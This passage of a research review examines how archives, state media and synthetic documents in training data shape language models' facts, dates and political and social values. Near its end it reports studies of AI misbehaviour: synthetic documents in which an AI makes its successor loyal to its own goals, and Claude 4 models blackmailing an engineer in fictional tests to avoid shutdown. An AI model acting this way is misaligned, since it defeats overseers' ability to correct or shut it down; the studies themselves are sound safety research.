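| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% |
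| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% |

All four models placed countries fairly close to their latest survey results, but they reproduced change over time less well. The last column shows how far the models moved the ten countries that had shifted steadily in one direction, when the prompt gave the year of each survey. Qwen captured the most movement, but its timing matched the real changes no better than when its steps were shuffled between periods. It seems to have applied a general trend towards secular and self-expression values without tracking when each country changed.

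Six countries, including India and Japan, reversed direction during the period, which gave the four models 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models turned sharply at the right time in seven cases, but they moved at least half as far as the country did in only four of those.

Open archives that stop in 1930 contain nothing about India after 1999. Newspapers and books from the survey years would be more useful. Older archives might give models a better starting point for changes over a century, but Daryani and colleagues did not test that. They also point out that a model may have the relevant information even when simply mentioning the year doesn't bring it out. If so, adding dates to the text that models already have might help more than adding new text.

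### Outdated medicine given as current

Medicine is a good field for studying outdated facts because its guidelines are dated and new versions explicitly replace old ones. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two that were simply wrong, and "I don't know".

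GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the two wrong options 2.9%. It chose the outdated answer about ten times as often as either wrong one, which is strong evidence that its mistakes came from older medical text rather than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated answer less than four times as often as either wrong one.

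The models were also bad at describing old advice. When Guan and colleagues asked about a superseded guideline and specified its year, the models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. So a model can give old advice as current and still fail to say what doctors recommended at the time.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions on which systematic reviews of medical research had changed their conclusion. One question was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found not enough evidence, and a 2019 review found that they may help a little. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three possible verdicts.

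On a larger set of 16,501 questions, the models did worse on recent reviews than on older ones. Older reviews also appeared more often in the training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, because they had had longer to spread across the web. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo 2 gave the outdated verdict less often than any other model.

Giving a model the current medical guideline helps only partly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the updated text for 1,709 revised recommendations. Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even for the strongest model, the gap was 20.1 percentage points.

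These studies all concern changes since about 2000, in text that was mostly already on the web. No one seems to have published a comparison of the medical advice given by a modern model trained with and without a large body of century-old medical text. The risk of outdated advice is probably small for well-known subjects. Modern text about smoking and lung cancer, for example, vastly outweighs anything an archive would add, and patients today don't word their questions like a medical book from 1890, so the model is less likely to answer like one.

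Obscure subjects are more worrying because there may be no modern page to contradict an old claim, such as a newspaper advertisement recommending a forgotten tonic for a rare complaint. A model may also learn the claim without learning when people believed it. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether 18 models could tell correct dates from incorrect ones for well-known facts. The best model could reliably tell them apart for only 6% of the facts.

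### Confusion about the present date

A model trained only on old text can easily be wrong about the present. For example, talkie gives the year as about 1860. An archive would not necessarily have the same effect on a modern model, which learns the date in other ways.

van Adrichem and colleagues showed that a model learns which year to state mainly in post-training. Before it, the year that a small OLMo 2 model gave varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Afterwards the model always said 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training conversations, the model said it was 2223, although its verb tenses still implied 2022. An archive in the pretraining text is therefore unlikely to change the stated year of a model whose post-training is modern.

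The year implied by a model's verb tenses comes from pretraining, so an archive could in principle affect it. That year depends on whether writers refer to a particular year in the past tense or in the present and future, rather than on the typical date in the text. In OLMo 2's pretraining text, the years that came up most often in phrases like "In 2008" were 2008 and 2010, but the model's tenses implied a year between 2021 and 2024. Text from before 1931 rarely mentions 2020, so it should have little effect on where the model switches between tenses. It could make the present tense slightly more likely after a date like 1890, because people writing in 1890 used it for that year.

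No one has tested this with an archive, and there is no sign yet that scanned books cause modern chatbots to mistake the year. A chatbot is more likely to state the correct year but still give a town's population from a 1910 directory as if it were current.

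## Do the place and politics of a text's origin shape a model's values?

The political origin of training text can change a model's judgments, at least when one institution supplies much of the text on a subject. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which further training on government-scripted Chinese news articles made a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. There is less evidence from archives, and the claim that colonial, missionary or party records would have a similar effect rests mostly on analogy with that experiment.

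### Polish models and the "Jewish question"

Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained three small models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, nearly all the documents are issues of periodicals, and about four fifths of the text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków. Kocur prompted the two larger models with a stock phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia" (Galicia was a province of Austria-Hungary). Both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller of the two wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a common antisemitic stereotype of the time. The larger imitated a population study and invented contradictory numbers, first 700,000 foreign Jews in Galicia and then only 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

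Kocur also tried a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that". The larger model continued with a birth notice, an exhibition and a meeting of millers, and mentioned no ethnic group.

One sample of each kind shows little about how often prejudice appears, so Kocur ran a larger screen on the biggest model, using prompts from documents that did not name any national, ethnic or religious group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) named one. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. If the other 288 are similar, about 1.2% of all the continuations contain prejudice against a named group. Because Kocur read only 32, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3%.

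The phrase "the Jewish question" already implies that Jews are a problem, and writers who used it in 1890 were often hostile. A hostile continuation therefore shows that the model has learned this kind of writing, but not how often the model produces it unprompted. A researcher could call the model thoroughly antisemitic or harmless, depending on whether they tested only the period phrase or only the Warsaw opening. Anyone releasing such a model to the public needs both results, because some users will type the old phrase, and a rate of 1.2% would still produce 12,000 prejudiced texts from a million ordinary prompts.

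The screen also counts only prejudice against national, ethnic and religious groups, so it would miss contempt for women. The results depend on which language model does the judging, too. When Kocur gave five current models the same written definition of prejudice and an earlier set of 301 flagged continuations, the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%.

These results can't separate the effect of place from that of era, because all the training text is both old and Polish. A model trained on English newspapers from 1890 might respond similarly to an equivalent phrase.

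### GPT-3's summaries of foreign texts

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) looked at place more directly, using a model trained on modern text. In 2021 the researchers tested an early version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that then had very little post-training and whose training text was about 93% English. The researchers, who between them had ties to ten countries, chose texts with clear values that they expected to conflict with mainstream American ones. They asked GPT-3 to summarise each text several times and checked whether the summaries kept the text's values.

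| Text | Summaries that kept its values | Example of one that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, which puts public safety before gun ownership | 4 of 6 | A warning that the government will confiscate all guns |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's wish to dominate women | 3 of 9 | Dating advice that women like dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 6 of 20 | A call to limit immigration |
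| French government statement on secularism | 1 of 12 | A claim that many people see Muslims as a threat to France |
| UN convention on women's right to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | A complaint that the UN's opinions about women are all bad |

Johnson and colleagues attribute the drift to the American text in GPT-3's training data. The firearms summary fits this explanation well, since it included a call for Australians to contact their representatives and protect a right to self-defence. The other cases are less clear. GPT-3 wrote the call to limit immigration in German, and many Germans were making that argument at the time. The claims about Muslims also resemble arguments that people make in France. In both cases, GPT-3 could have been repeating the arguments of the speaker's local opponents.

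The prompts may have contributed too. Half the English summaries used the instruction "TL;DR", internet forum shorthand for "too long; didn't read". If a model draws more on sources that resemble its prompt, "TL;DR" would favour forum posts, which tend to be more opinionated than laws and speeches.

The researchers also suggest that texts drafted by many countries are less prone to this kind of drift. They tested two such texts, and the second supports this less than they say. The second text was a UNESCO recommendation that those who build and use AI should reduce its environmental damage, but several of the published summaries instead praise AI as a tool against climate change.

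This is reasonable evidence that a base model could replace a text's values with different ones. It is weak evidence that the training text's American origin was the cause, because the researchers chose texts they expected to drift and had no model trained on text from elsewhere for comparison.

### Measuring the politics of training text

A stronger test would measure the politics of the training text as well as the answers. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, partly by continuing the next-token training of existing models on partisan text. They found that models had political leanings that reinforced the polarisation in their training text, and that these leanings affected hate speech and misinformation detectors built on the models. Similarly, a library that used an archive-trained model to flag offensive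 material could end up applying the archive's idea of what is offensive.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled at least 140,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train three open models. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers also scored each dataset on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. Each score was the number of documents in favour minus the number opposed, divided by the total of both, so 300 in favour and 100 opposed would give 0.5.

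They then scored the models on the same issues, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's scores tracked those of its training data, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Dataset (model) | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
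| Dolma 3, pretraining (OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, mid-training (OLMo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example conversations, post-training (OLMo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference judgments, post-training (OLMo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

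The correlations between models' opinions and their pretraining datasets are high, except for Pythia's, which was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers. However, the datasets' scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would probably match another developer's dataset nearly as well as its own. The study therefore cannot show that different text would have produced different opinions, and Ceron and colleagues call the link associative. Training on a large archive of nineteenth-century newspapers would be a better test, because the archive would probably differ from these datasets much more than they differ from one another.

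*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well ten models predicted the speeches and programmes of political parties, in 37 languages, instead of asking the models for opinions. In ten of the languages, it ranked party families from 0 (worst predicted) to 4 (best), so each family would average 2 if a model predicted none consistently better than the others. Social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

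A model can predict a political party's texts poorly because they are rare or use unusual words, even if its answers don't oppose the party. Similarly, training a model on a nationalist newspaper from 1910 would make it better at predicting nationalist writing, but might not change its advice about immigration.

### An experiment with government-scripted news

The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from Waight and colleagues, whose work on Chinese state media in web corpora also included a controlled experiment. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned very little Chinese, and gave it continued pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

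- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- ordinary web pages

Every version then received the same English post-training. The researchers asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether the new version's answer or the original's was more favourable to the Chinese government. When the questions were in Chinese, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two sets also pushed the answers in the government's favour, but less strongly.

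With 64,000 documents, the versions gave quite different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

| Added text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy |

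The comparison between the two kinds of news is especially useful because the articles differed mainly in who wrote them and in their wording. Both sets were in Chinese and covered similar subjects at similar times, and the starting model and post-training were identical.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a commercial model. Llama 2's original training data had so little Chinese that the new articles made up much of the Chinese text it was trained on. The articles also came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they don't claim to have reproduced how companies train their models.

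Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of one kind of text, repeats its main ideas in the same words, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. A smaller case study of national vaccine schedules suggested that institutions other than state media can also influence models this way.

### Archives that one institution wrote

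The experiment used recent news, so we can only infer that its results extend to archives. The effect would probably also vary by type of record.

Missionary records could have the largest effect in languages with little writing online. The hymn books, school primers and magazines that a mission press printed in such a language might make up a large share of the text a model can learn from. If they made up 30% of it, and the answer rates matched the earlier example about working wives (90% in the old source and 10% elsewhere), the model would give the old answer to a neutrally worded question 34% of the time. The model could also adopt the mission's vocabulary of sin and salvation as its normal way of discussing morality in that language, even with speakers who are not Christian.

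Colonial administrations mostly wrote in English, French and other languages in which models already have plenty of text, so their records should have the most influence on subjects that few other people wrote about, such as land disputes in one district. These records are also less uniform than scripted news. Officials disagreed with each other in internal files, which often include petitions and court testimony from the people they governed, though usually through a translator or clerk. A library that scans only the published reports will miss most of those disagreements.

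Official gazettes are long and repetitive, but much of their text is appointments, tenders and legal notices, which express few opinions. They would probably affect a model's factual assumptions more than its values. Party newspapers in one-party states are much closer to the Chinese case, because they repeated the same slogans about the same subjects for decades. Most of those papers are from after 1930, so fewer of them are in the open collections.

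A model may do little harm by favourably describing a government that no longer exists. Adopting that government's terms could have more lasting effects, for example if the model calls a conquest "pacification" in answers about other wars.

An archive can also hold more official text than its catalogue shows. Only 12% of the web documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site. Newspapers in 1900 also printed official statements, sometimes without identifying them as official. A curator who judges political origin by the publisher's name would miss such text.

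### What national and minority-language archives could add

The same reasoning supports adding archives in smaller languages. If an institution has more influence where text is scarce, so does a library that adds independent text. State media supply a large part of the web text in some of these languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the share as high as 17.8% for Uyghur. Older Uyghur books and newspapers would add text that today's Chinese government did not control. But old text isn't automatically independent, since a Swedish mission press in Kashgar printed some of the early works in Uyghur.

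Kocur's Polish models provide a measured result from a library collection, though for prediction rather than values. On scanned period text that the models had not trained on, the largest needed 1.15 bits per byte. Bielik, a modern Polish model with more than four times as many parameters, needed 1.58, so the old periodicals contained something it had not learned. On literary works transcribed in modern spelling, the gap almost disappeared, at 1.09 against 1.11. Much of the advantage on the scans may therefore come from familiarity with old spelling and OCR errors. Bielik may also have already learned from the literary works, which are free online, but not from the periodicals.

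To show an effect on values, researchers would need something like two Norwegian models that differ only in whether they were trained on the National Library of Norway's collection. They could then ask both models questions on which Norwegians and Americans disagree. If the model trained on the collection gave answers closer to Norwegian opinion, the collection would have changed the model's values as well as improved its Norwegian.

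A national collection can have its own imbalance. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Norwegian schools pressed Sámi children to give up their language. The library presumably holds far more text defending this policy than text by Sámi writers who opposed it. Adding the whole collection to the training data could make a model less American but also less favourable to the Sámi.

### Language, developer and post-training

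Comparing existing models from different countries can't show whether the origin of their training text shapes their values, because the models differ in too many other ways. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it applies. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its training data than in a model that supports many languages, but its Russian developer also decides which answers are acceptable.

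The law can also affect a model's answers. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. The result was the same in English, so Chinese text may not explain the difference. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A developer can meet that requirement in post-training or by filtering the answers, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

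Asking one model the same question in two languages avoids differences between developers. In a blind test, Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, which was no different from chance. The researchers also studied 37 countries where one language predominates. In those with less press freedom, models favoured the government more in the local language than in English.

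These comparisons leave two other explanations open. Ordinary Chinese writers may also be kinder to China than English-language writers are, without any instructions from the state. Developers also don't always treat languages alike. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers gave its Russian data extra filtering to remove state propaganda, partly because they were concerned about a network of more than 190 websites. The network published 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. If the model's answers in Russian and Latvian differed, the filtering could be the reason.

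Post-training complicates comparisons even between models with similar pretraining data. In the example conversations used to post-train OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining text. Two models could therefore differ politically because of a fairly small set of conversations unrelated to where their books came from.

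Using Polish newspapers would avoid most of these problems. Before 1918 most Poles lived under Austrian, Russian or German rule, and Kocur's catalogue usually records where each document was published. About 59% of the scanned text comes from Austria-Hungary and 19% from the Russian Empire. The Russian part is roughly 1.3 billion tokens, enough for a model slightly larger than Kocur's smallest by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers could train one model on the Russian part and another on an equal amount of Austrian text from the same decades, with no post-training, and compare what the models write about the tsar, the emperor and the Jews of Galicia. They would have to vary the spelling of the prompts, because newer spellings were about twice as common in print from the Russian Empire, and a prompt in one spelling could favour one of the models.

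## Does added text change a modern model's values, and does post-training undo it?

A small amount of added text can change how a modern model behaves, and some of the change can survive post-training. But the best experiments used short synthetic documents that all made the same point, not old books. Whether an archive would have a similar effect depends on how much it resembles those documents and on which subjects post-training covers.

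### The missing experiment

Historical models learn from old text alone, whereas an archive would be a small part of a commercial model's training data. No one seems to have published an experiment that varies the share of archive text in a modern corpus and then measures the model's values. Luo and colleagues list a similar gap among the limitations of TypewriterLM, since they did not systematically study the effect of mixing ratios among its old sources.

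Other studies cover parts of the question. The Chinese news experiment measured political answers, but it used recent text and added it to a finished model. The Lüshi-1840 study added old records to a training corpus but tested only what the model knew. Cost probably isn't the main obstacle. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch can cost about $35,000, so a well-funded university group could afford to train a series of models with different shares of archive text.

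### One per cent of documents about AI

That cost estimate comes from the nearest controlled evidence. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave badly partly because so much of their training text describes AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and changed only the text about AI:

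- The unmodified model had the ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, they removed most documents that discuss AI.
- Two more models had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one model's documents an AI in a high-stakes situation does the right thing, and in the other's it does the harmful thing.

Other language models wrote the documents, which imitated news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The researchers produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of 2,671 questions. They produced none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread to new situations.

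On the questions with matching documents, the unmodified model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The positive documents cut the rate to 9%, and the negative ones raised it to 51%. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate to 31%, so adding positive documents worked much better than filtering. On the held-out questions, the positive documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the negative documents made no difference.

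The rise to 51% is hard to interpret, because a model that picks at random would score 50%. The unmodified model and the one with negative documents therefore both showed little preference. The unmodified model also tended to choose options by their position in the list. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, this would push its score towards 50%, whatever it had learned about AI.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They retested the models with a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model with positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. The model with negative documents did so 21% of the time, which was also less often than the model with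 no added documents.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it later. If this also holds for social attitudes, a model trained on many openly prejudiced editorials could end up less prejudiced after post-training than one trained on few. This is speculative, and the next set of results suggests the opposite.

### Adding the documents late

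The researchers also tried adding the documents only near the end. One group of models had them only in mid-training, the last 9% or so of the run. Another had them only in a short final stage of a billion tokens, of which half were synthetic documents. Both groups had about 500 million tokens of added text, less than 0.1% of everything they were trained on. These are the rates of misaligned choices:

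| Added documents | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matching questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Negative, mid-training only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Negative, final stage only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
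| Positive, mid-training only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Positive, final stage only | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Negative documents added late in training did affect answers to the held-out questions, and part of the effect remained after post-training. They had a larger effect than eleven times as many documents spread over the whole run. Late text also had a large effect for its size on the verb tenses of the OLMo 2 models, so saving an archive for mid-training could increase its influence.

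Post-training also removed more of the negative effect than of the positive one. The positive documents, when added throughout, kept about two thirds of their advantage over the unmodified model, while the late negative documents kept only about a third of their effect. This comparison is rough because the system prompt lowered the rates after post-training. A likely reason for the difference is that post-training pushes towards good behaviour, as the positive documents do, and against the effect of the negative ones. Post-training should therefore remove a larger share of the influence of old opinions that conflict with a developer's values than of those that agree with them.

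Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance. Their post-training also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly addressed the power-seeking and deception that they tested. More of the effect may therefore have survived than if the post-training had targeted those behaviours. Commercial developers also use several methods that the study left out, including more reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

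### Would old books do the same?

The synthetic documents were about AI, and the researchers tested how the model behaved as an AI. An editorial against working wives doesn't describe an AI assistant, so its opinions may carry over less to how the model behaves as one.

The personality tests in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that even the targeted documents had fairly narrow effects. The positive documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but scores for broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness hardly changed. Post-training then removed most of the differences in manipulativeness and psychopathy.

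The documents were also unusually concentrated, with roughly 2 million tokens about each question's scenario, all with the same moral. That is only as much text as eight average Harvard volumes hold. To give one subject the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a developer would need about 56 million tokens, or 230 volumes. A large research library may well have 230 volumes that discuss the duties of wives at length, but their authors disagreed with each other, and the web already has plenty of text on the subject. The web presumably has far less about what an AI should do when it designs its successor, so there was less other text to counteract the effect of the synthetic documents.

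The form of the text may also matter. Tice and colleagues tried a different positive mixture made from public-domain fiction, into which a language model had written kind and reliable AI characters, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. This worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers think one reason may be that most of the words in a novel describe plot, scenery and other characters. By the same reasoning, a sermon or an editorial should influence a model's values more per page than a novel with the same attitude in the background.

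### Descriptions of people

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), a more recent experiment, used text about humans and also varied the amount. The researchers wrote four matched sets of documents about people who use AI chatbots. The tasks and settings were the same in each set, but the users' usual motive differed: helping others, exploiting others, ordinary self-interest, or simply getting a job done. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each set.

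The dose test kept the amount of training fixed and replaced part of the ordinary web text with documents about exploitative users. Without these documents, the model agreed 13.3% of the time that users are mostly exploitative. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, it agreed 64.4% of the time. A small share of the training text was therefore enough to change a factual assumption about people.

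Behaviour followed the dose less closely. In a game, the model received $10 and could send some of it to a stranger, who would get three times the amount and might return part of it. Raising the dose from 1% to 100% reduced the average amount sent only from $4.38 to $3.51.

At the full dose, the documents affected much more than beliefs about chatbot users. The model trained on documents about exploitative users judged 78% of harmless requests to be ill-intentioned, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It also behaved worse. Kumar and colleagues put one copy in a simulated fishing village with four ordinary agents, and in all 15 runs the copy planned to mislead its neighbours and the lake ran out of fish before the year was over. Its training did not directly tell it to exploit anyone, because the documents described what users do.

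This makes it more plausible that archives could affect a model's values. Old books contain many confident descriptions of servants, immigrants or colonised peoples as dishonest, and a model could learn to treat people accordingly without adopting any stated moral rule. The content seems to matter more than a gloomy tone, since models trained on sad stories in which no one was to blame did not become suspicious of users.

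But the documents presented the users' motives as an established finding, with none of the disagreement found in a library. The researchers also trained an assistant that had already been through post-training, and did not repeat the usual post-training afterwards. Their results therefore give no direct evidence about whether an attitude learned in pretraining survives post-training.

### Llama 3, century by century

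In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained modern models on real historical text. They worried that AI systems might lock in present-day moral views, and wanted to study how morals had changed before so that models could learn to keep up with future changes. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they continued pretraining the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on text from that century alone, which produced 18 models. The text came from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, a collection of early English books and a collection of legal documents.

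This is closer than talkie to a modern model with an added archive, because Llama 3 had already learned from the web. It still isn't the missing experiment, because the added training stage used only text from the chosen century and the researchers did not test other proportions.

Qiu and colleagues built a test of the models' values with 5,104 questions, including moral dilemmas and questions about a model's general view of the world. They reduced the answers to scores on 19 scales and used these to compare other models with the historical ones. For example, one task is to keep a model's values close to those of each successive century's model.

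The scores could show whether the sixteenth-century model gives more weight to authority than the twentieth-century one. But the trends that Qiu and colleagues chart, such as a peak in religion in the sixteenth century, come from an analysis of the training texts, so they do not show how much the models' answers changed with the texts. Anyone could find out by downloading the models and comparing their answers, although Llama 3 is now an old model.

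After training on the historical text, each model went through post-training on conversations that GPT-4 had selected as timeless and free of moral preferences. This was a sensible attempt to keep post-training from erasing the differences between centuries, but a modern model like GPT-4 may not detect moral assumptions that most people now share.

### What talkie learned from Claude

Post-training can give a model modern values even when its pretraining text contains almost none. Talkie is the clearest case. After the first round of training on old manuals, Levine and colleagues wrote prompts for common tasks, such as summarising a document or answering a direct question. Talkie produced several answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Claude's average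 rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

In the last round, Levine and colleagues trained talkie on selected conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Each step was meant to make talkie easier to talk to, not to change its opinions. But a judge that scores clear and considerate answers higher may also score considerate opinions higher, and they concede that this kind of feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. They hope to use historical base models as judges in future.

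It is unclear how far talkie's values moved. In *Timeo Danaos* (2026), an independent researcher reports that the post-trained model evaluates the relation between the Catholic Church and liberal democracy in terms that only became standard after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, and attributes this to post-training. The evidence is weak because it rests on two tests of one subject, and liberal Catholics such as Montalembert had argued for reconciling the Church with liberal democracy a century earlier. Temporal leakage could also explain the result, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

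Luo and colleagues took much stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its example conversations comes from a passage written before 1914 and may contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects any answer that breaks the rule. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then trained their own historical model to write questions for other old passages, which produced 287,860 more question-and-answer pairs.

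The loss in quality seems to have been modest. On 376 suitable prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose one version of TypewriterLM over GPT-1900 46.5% of the time. GPT-1900 is smaller, but it learned to converse from answers a modern model had written freely.

The rule controls vocabulary better than values. For example, a passage arguing that a wife ought not to work contains all the words needed to say "a wife ought to work". A modern language model also filtered the pairs for quality, and it could have favoured passages with agreeable opinions. Still, far less modern judgment can enter this way than through Claude's own conversation. Nobody seems to have compared how TypewriterLM and talkie answer moral questions to see whether the difference in post-training affects their answers.

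### Which stage overwrites a preference?

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use methods such as DPO, which train it on comparisons between answers. The first stage seems to affect values much more. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through both stages and found that their stances on subjects such as abortion formed during supervised fine-tuning. Those stances hardly changed when the models were then trained with three comparison methods on two popular sets of preference judgments.

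Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether more training can remove a preference. They used American survey questions on which most Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. Their agreement score is the share of Democratic answers among the questions on which a model gives either party's answer, so a score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither party.

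The researchers fine-tuned eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, and the versions' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture, brought every version to about 0.5. DPO on an even mixture instead left them close to their first-round scores. DPO moved an extreme version to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party.

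If training on an archive made a model less favourable to working wives, supervised fine-tuning on modern conversations about the subject would probably reverse the change, but training on preference judgments alone might not. A developer who used neutral tasks for the supervised fine-tuning, as Qiu and colleagues tried to do, could leave more of the old attitude in place.

The result is hard to apply to archives for two reasons. First, the preferences that Liu and colleagues removed came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and preferences absorbed from billions of tokens in pretraining may be harder to shift. Second, they tested removal only on questions that the new training data covered in different words. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning moved a model's answers less on questions outside the training data. This matters for archives because a developer's training conversations can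 cover abortion and working wives, but not every subject in a library.

Two of their other findings help to explain how modern values get into a model. When the model answered directly, supervised fine-tuning exaggerated the imbalance in its data, so conversations that mostly favour one view can produce a model that favours it even more strongly. And when one model learned from another's answers to ordinary tasks, it picked up the teacher's political preferences, even though none of the tasks required an opinion. Claude could have influenced talkie's values in the same way, through conversations about recipes or letter-writing. The conversations that GPT-4 chose for *ProgressGym* may not have been neutral either, because one of their sources, the Alpaca dataset, consists of answers from an OpenAI model.

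### Where post-training does not reach

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI, because post-training had included little safety training for such situations. That training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the models acted on their own with access to tools such as email. One piece of evidence was that the models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

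Most of an archive's influence might therefore appear in tasks that post-training did not cover. A chatbot might firmly support a married woman's right to work when asked its opinion, because post-training covers such questions, but still mark down a married woman when it sorts job applications on its own. Nobody has tested this for archives, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on opinion questions alone.

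The study also found large differences in how well various kinds of training generalise:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.
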